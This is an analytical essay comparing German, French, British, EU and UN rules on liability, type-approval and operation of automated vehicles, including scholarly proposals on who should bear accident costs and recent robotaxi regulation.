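Germany and the UK both passed special rules. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas explain in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that the German Road Traffic Act focuses on the liability of the holder and driver, while the British Act of 2018 focuses on insurance.

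Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017. A person who switches on a highly or fully automated system still counts as the driver. The driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the car gives a warning or the need is obvious. The holder remains liable without fault, up to €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage if the automated system was in use. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system and when it prompts the driver to take over, which helps an insurer decide whether it has a case against the manufacturer.

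Bertolini and the economist Massimo Riccaboni criticised this arrangement in *Grounding the case for a European approach* (2020). They argue that people are bad at supervising machines, so a duty to stay ready will lead to disputes over whether the driver was careless or the warning system defective. They also fear that victims will find it harder than in the UK to know whom to sue. That worry seems exaggerated for the cyclist, who can claim from the holder's insurer whatever the driver did. It is more convincing for the injured holder, whose compulsory insurance covers only damage to others.

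The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 closes that gap. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate both the people outside it and the insured person inside, so in the example the insurer would pay both the cyclist and the holder. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable, including the manufacturer. Ciacli's *Liability for Self-Driving Cars* describes this as a no-fault compensation system and notes that the insurer can sue the manufacturer under consumer protection law or in negligence. Of the rules compared here, the Act comes closest to what Schellekens recommended, because it covers the car's own user and lets the insurer recover from others who are liable.

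Under the Act, the person in charge receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. The insurer may also refuse to pay an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

Bertolini and Riccaboni expect insurers to use these exceptions in most cases and warn that victims may go without compensation. By their account of the Act, however, the exceptions mainly put the car's user at risk. If a user's neglected update injures a cyclist, the insurer pays the cyclist and may then recover the money from the user. Their objection to the duty to update is stronger, because people often postpone updates, while a manufacturer could install them overnight or prevent the car from starting until it was safe to drive.

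### A single liable party

Bertolini and Riccaboni propose making one party liable to the victim for every accident, whether or not there was a defect or a mistake. This party could be the owner or the manufacturer, and would insure against the risk. It might then recover money from others, but the victim would not have to wait for those claims to be settled.

They reason that existing law makes owners pay for accidents that other people caused, because proving a defect is too difficult and expensive. In their model, a user's expected burden is

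*U* + *E* × (*P* + *I*)

where *U* is the cost of accidents for which the user is responsible, *P* the manufacturer's share and *I* the share of those who run the roads and data services. *E* measures how inefficient the legal system is, from 0 to 1. Suppose the yearly costs per car are €200, €700 and €100. With a perfect legal system (*E* = 0) the user bears €200. If no claim against the others ever succeeds (*E* = 1), the user bears all €1,000. The larger *E* is, the less a buyer gains from letting the car drive. The formula leaves out other benefits, such as free time during the journey, so it may overstate how much liability discourages buyers.

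The choice of who is liable would also affect how cars are designed. An owner who pays for every accident will want to decide when to use the automated mode, so manufacturers would probably keep the steering wheel. A manufacturer that pays for everything, including the user's mistakes, would rather remove the human driver. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect owner liability to do little to speed up the transition to automated cars, and manufacturer liability to speed it up considerably.

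This differs sharply from Bertolini's earlier proposal to free manufacturers of certified cars from liability. Both proposals separate compensation from the search for a defect, but under the later one the manufacturer could bear the whole cost. A manufacturer could insure its entire fleet and add the premium to the price of each car. The chilling effect would remain, however, for the first cars of a new kind, because nobody can yet estimate their accident costs.

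The EU has not adopted either version. Under the 2024 directive, an insurer that takes over a victim's claim still has to prove a defect, but the new rules on evidence will make it easier to recover the money from the manufacturer.

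## Traffic law and type-approval

An automated car can carry people only if traffic law allows a machine to drive and an authority has certified that the car's model meets technical requirements (type-approval). Schellekens discussed both conditions because a manufacturer whose car failed either one would be in a weak position in court.

### The driver in the Vienna Convention

Most European countries base their traffic codes on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8(1) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 8(5), drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times, and under Article 13(1), they must keep them under control in all circumstances. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic has similar rules.

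These treaties bind states, not carmakers, but a breach could still affect a lawsuit. If the law requires a driver and the car has none, the victim can argue, in Schellekens's words, that the "automated vehicle should not have been on the road in the first place", however well it drove. He thought that even uncertainty on this point could make manufacturers more hesitant.

An automated car must also follow the ordinary rules on overtaking, junctions and prudent driving. Schellekens saw little room to rewrite them, because automated cars will share the road with human drivers for the foreseeable future. He regarded obedience to the existing rules as a minimum requirement before anyone can realistically consider introducing the technology.

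In 2014 the countries agreed on an amendment, Article 8(5bis), which took effect in March 2016. It allows a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system meets international technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Schellekens expected the amendment to resolve the question of whether a driver must be present.

He was too optimistic, because the amendment concerns the duty of control in Articles 8(5) and 13(1) and leaves the requirement of a driver in Article 8(1) unchanged. It therefore helped a car with somebody in the driver's seat, but not an empty taxi. Even the occupied car's legal position was uncertain. According to a working group's paper, *WG2 conclusions/recommendations on road safety*, governments were still discussing whether the conventions covered SAE levels 3 and 4 if a driver was able to take control.

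Article 34bis deals with the missing driver directly. The text, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that controls a vehicle on a sustained basis. This includes watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and braking. While a vehicle uses such a system, the Convention treats the driver requirement as satisfied, on two conditions:

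- The system complies with national technical regulations and any applicable international ones.
- It complies with national legislation on its operation.

The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank (*Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*). It does not assign the driver's duties, such as stopping after a crash, to anyone else. Each country has to do that itself, as the British Department for Transport points out in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021). The department calls the amendment a mere clarification for the UK because, in its view, both conventions were already flexible enough. If that reading is right, the legal obstacle was smaller than Schellekens feared, though a manufacturer could hardly rely on one government's interpretation in another country.

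Article 34bis also applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so one country's permission for driverless taxis does not entitle them to operate in another.

### From national exemptions to EU type-approval

In early 2015 the British government chose a code of practice for tests of automated cars instead of certification. It reasoned that certification rules would take too long to write and were too difficult while the field was still developing. Schellekens cited this reasoning in his case for keeping manufacturers liable. He also wanted harmonised requirements, because national ones might diverge or suit only local conditions.

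Manufacturers did have one route to approval, an exemption for technologies that EU vehicle rules do not cover. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in 2019, one member state assesses the vehicle's safety, and the others recognise the result through a Commission decision.

Exemptions can extend one national authority's judgement to the whole EU. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council warned in April that a committee in Brussels might soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval. Tesla's system is only partially automated and the driver must keep supervising it, but the objection would apply more strongly to a driverless car.

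The first common rules, UN Regulation 157, took effect in January 2021 and covered only automated lane keeping in passenger cars. Connected Automated Driving, an information site on automated transport, classifies this as SAE level 3. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. If that person does not respond, the car must stop itself.

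Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, adopted in November 2019, had already created a legal basis for going further. It distinguishes automated vehicles, which can drive for certain periods without continuous supervision but still need a driver to intervene, from fully automated vehicles, which need no supervision. It lists what the technical rules for both must cover, including systems that replace the driver's control and recorders for crash data, and leaves the details to the Commission.

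The Commission supplied them for fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The regulation covers three uses:

- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area,
- driving between two fixed points on a predefined route, and
- automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself.

It does not cover a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go. Approval was also limited to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year in the EU.

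That limit allows trials but not mass production. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A single model would need more than five years to reach that number under the EU limit.

The Commission has repeatedly postponed lifting the limit. In the recitals of the 2022 regulation, it promised rules for unlimited series by July 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) told a member of Parliament that it would extend the rules for valet parking that year and those for the other uses by 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules for valet parking in March 2026 but kept the limit for robotaxis, shuttles and goods vehicles. A companion act published in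 June, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), added valet parking to the list of systems that qualify for approval in unlimited numbers.

Parking is much easier to regulate than driving in traffic. While parking, the car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. No authority could reasonably set the same requirements for a car on a motorway.

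### How safe the rules require a car to be

For road traffic, the 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It suggests, as an example, a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data. At an average speed of 50 km/h, this is one death per 500 million kilometres. The approach resembles Schellekens's statistical standard, but it counts deaths instead of insurance payouts.

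Nobody can prove in advance that a car meets such a target. A manufacturer running 1,500 cars on the road for ten hours a day would need almost two years to complete ten million hours, and one death more or less in that time would be weak evidence of the true rate. Schellekens's statistical standard has the same problem.

The UN's new rules respond by examining the manufacturer as well as the car. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes a session report in which the drafters explain that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three other things:

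- a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks,
- a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road.

Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and the car must store safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended about ninety older regulations so they can apply to cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers buses and lorries as well as cars.

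UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This falls between Schellekens's two standards. A competent driver is sober and awake, so the rule requires more than an improvement on the average of all human driving, but it does not require the system to match the best driver in the world. The automated cars in the earlier example do well under this rule if an authority compares total deaths, but badly if it assesses each accident separately, as Schellekens feared judges would.

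Authorities can therefore specify far more than they could in 2015. But they mostly certify that a manufacturer has made a convincing argument and is organised to act on new evidence. A hazard that nobody thought of can be missing from that argument. Schellekens's reason for keeping manufacturers liable is weaker than it was but still sound, and Bertolini's exemption for certified cars would need more detailed standards than these.

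Regulation 185 is probably not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, gave the date as January 2027 in the Straits Times report. His date fits the usual procedure better, since countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU, Japan and the UK, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

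### Who answers for the driving

Type-approval does not determine who commits the offence when an automated car runs a red light. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues point out in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles* that the EU has no common standard for how attentive a person must be at SAE level 3. The EU also leaves the operation of level 4 vehicles to national law. Three countries have adopted different rules.

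Germany's 2017 law still required a human driver to stay ready to take over. A further law, in force since 28 July 2021, no longer requires a driver for vehicles up to level 4 in defined operating areas, according to Financier Worldwide's *The road to autonomous vehicles in Europe*. Instead, a technical supervisor must be available remotely. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre it proposes, for example when roadworks block its lane, but does not have to watch it constantly. The holder must maintain the vehicle, store its operating data and insure the supervisor's liability too.

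France dealt mainly with criminal law. Under an ordinance of April 2021, drivers are not criminally liable for what the car does while an automated system controls it, if they use the system as intended. They become responsible again if they fail to respond to a request to take over. If somebody dies or is injured while the system is driving, the manufacturer can be criminally liable, but only if it was at fault. Compensation for the victim still follows the general rules on traffic accidents.

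The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, separates the roles more clearly. A company that wants its car to count as self-driving must become an "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the user is asked to take over and does not do so within the time allowed. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

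| | Germany | France | Great Britain under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel while the system drives | Still the driver; may look away but must be ready to take over | Free of criminal liability for the car's manoeuvres; must respond to a request | Immune from prosecution for the car's driving; must respond to a request |
| Company's responsibility for the driving | Mainly product liability | Criminal liability for death or injury, if at fault | Regulatory penalties for the authorised entity |
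| Vehicle with nobody in charge on board | Technical supervisor and an approved area | Remote supervision on a predefined route or in a predefined zone | Licensed operator |

The British model gives the user the clearest position, because a person who is allowed to look away is not also legally the driver. It also creates a new risk for manufacturers, which can lose their authorisation after a series of crashes. That risk may make them as cautious as the fear of lawsuits would, so the Act could partly replace the chilling effect of liability with a new one.

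The Act also adopts two safety standards. The government's safety principles must aim to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make roads safer overall. Schellekens would have accepted the overall improvement alone.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. In June 2025 the British government said it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward the first small trials of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

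### Driverless services in Europe

Some vehicles were driving with no one on board before the recent robotaxi projects. In November 2022 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a system by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz that parks cars in a garage at Stuttgart airport. In 2025 a driverless minibus began running without staff at a business park near Valence in France, under a French test permit.

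Robotaxis came later, with trials about to start across Europe "seven years behind schedule" in June 2026, according to *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*, an AFP story in Digital Journal. The same month, Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026) reported that the EU wanted to speed up their arrival. By September, the number of autonomous vehicles was growing, according to Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026). These reports are best read with care, because many "autonomous" vehicles carry a safety driver, who is legally the driver, and trials of such vehicles do not need most of the special rules described above.

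A commercial service with empty cars needs several permits. In Germany, the operator must have

- an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority,
- approval of the operating area from the authority responsible under state law, and
- a passenger transport licence if it charges fares.

An EU approval under the 2022 regulation can take the place of the national vehicle permit, but not of the other two.

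The long delay does not prove that liability law held the cars back. According to the AFP report in the Straits Times, safety concerns and the cost of development slowed progress, and manufacturers feared that national rules would shut their vehicles out of other markets. The report does not mention liability. A short news story cannot rule out a chilling effect from liability law, but it supports the simpler explanation that the cars were not ready.

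### How far the EU-wide solution exists

The cross-border use that Schellekens wanted is only partly possible today.

If a German driver takes a car with an approved lane-keeping system to another member state, the technical approval remains valid, but local law decides whether the driver may read while the system is on. The software must also follow local traffic rules. A proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would require manufacturers to show how they had checked those rules for each territory, and to inform the authorities there at least 30 days before approval. Associations of carmakers and suppliers oppose compulsory advance notice but are willing to share the documents.

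A robotaxi company faces more obstacles. It can obtain one EU small-series approval for its vehicle, but it needs a new operating area and new local permits in every country it enters. The EU has harmonised much of vehicle approval, while permission to operate remains national. Article 34bis reinforces this division by making the legality of driverless operation depend on each state's own legislation. The EU has not yet created a common approval for privately owned cars that need no driver at all.
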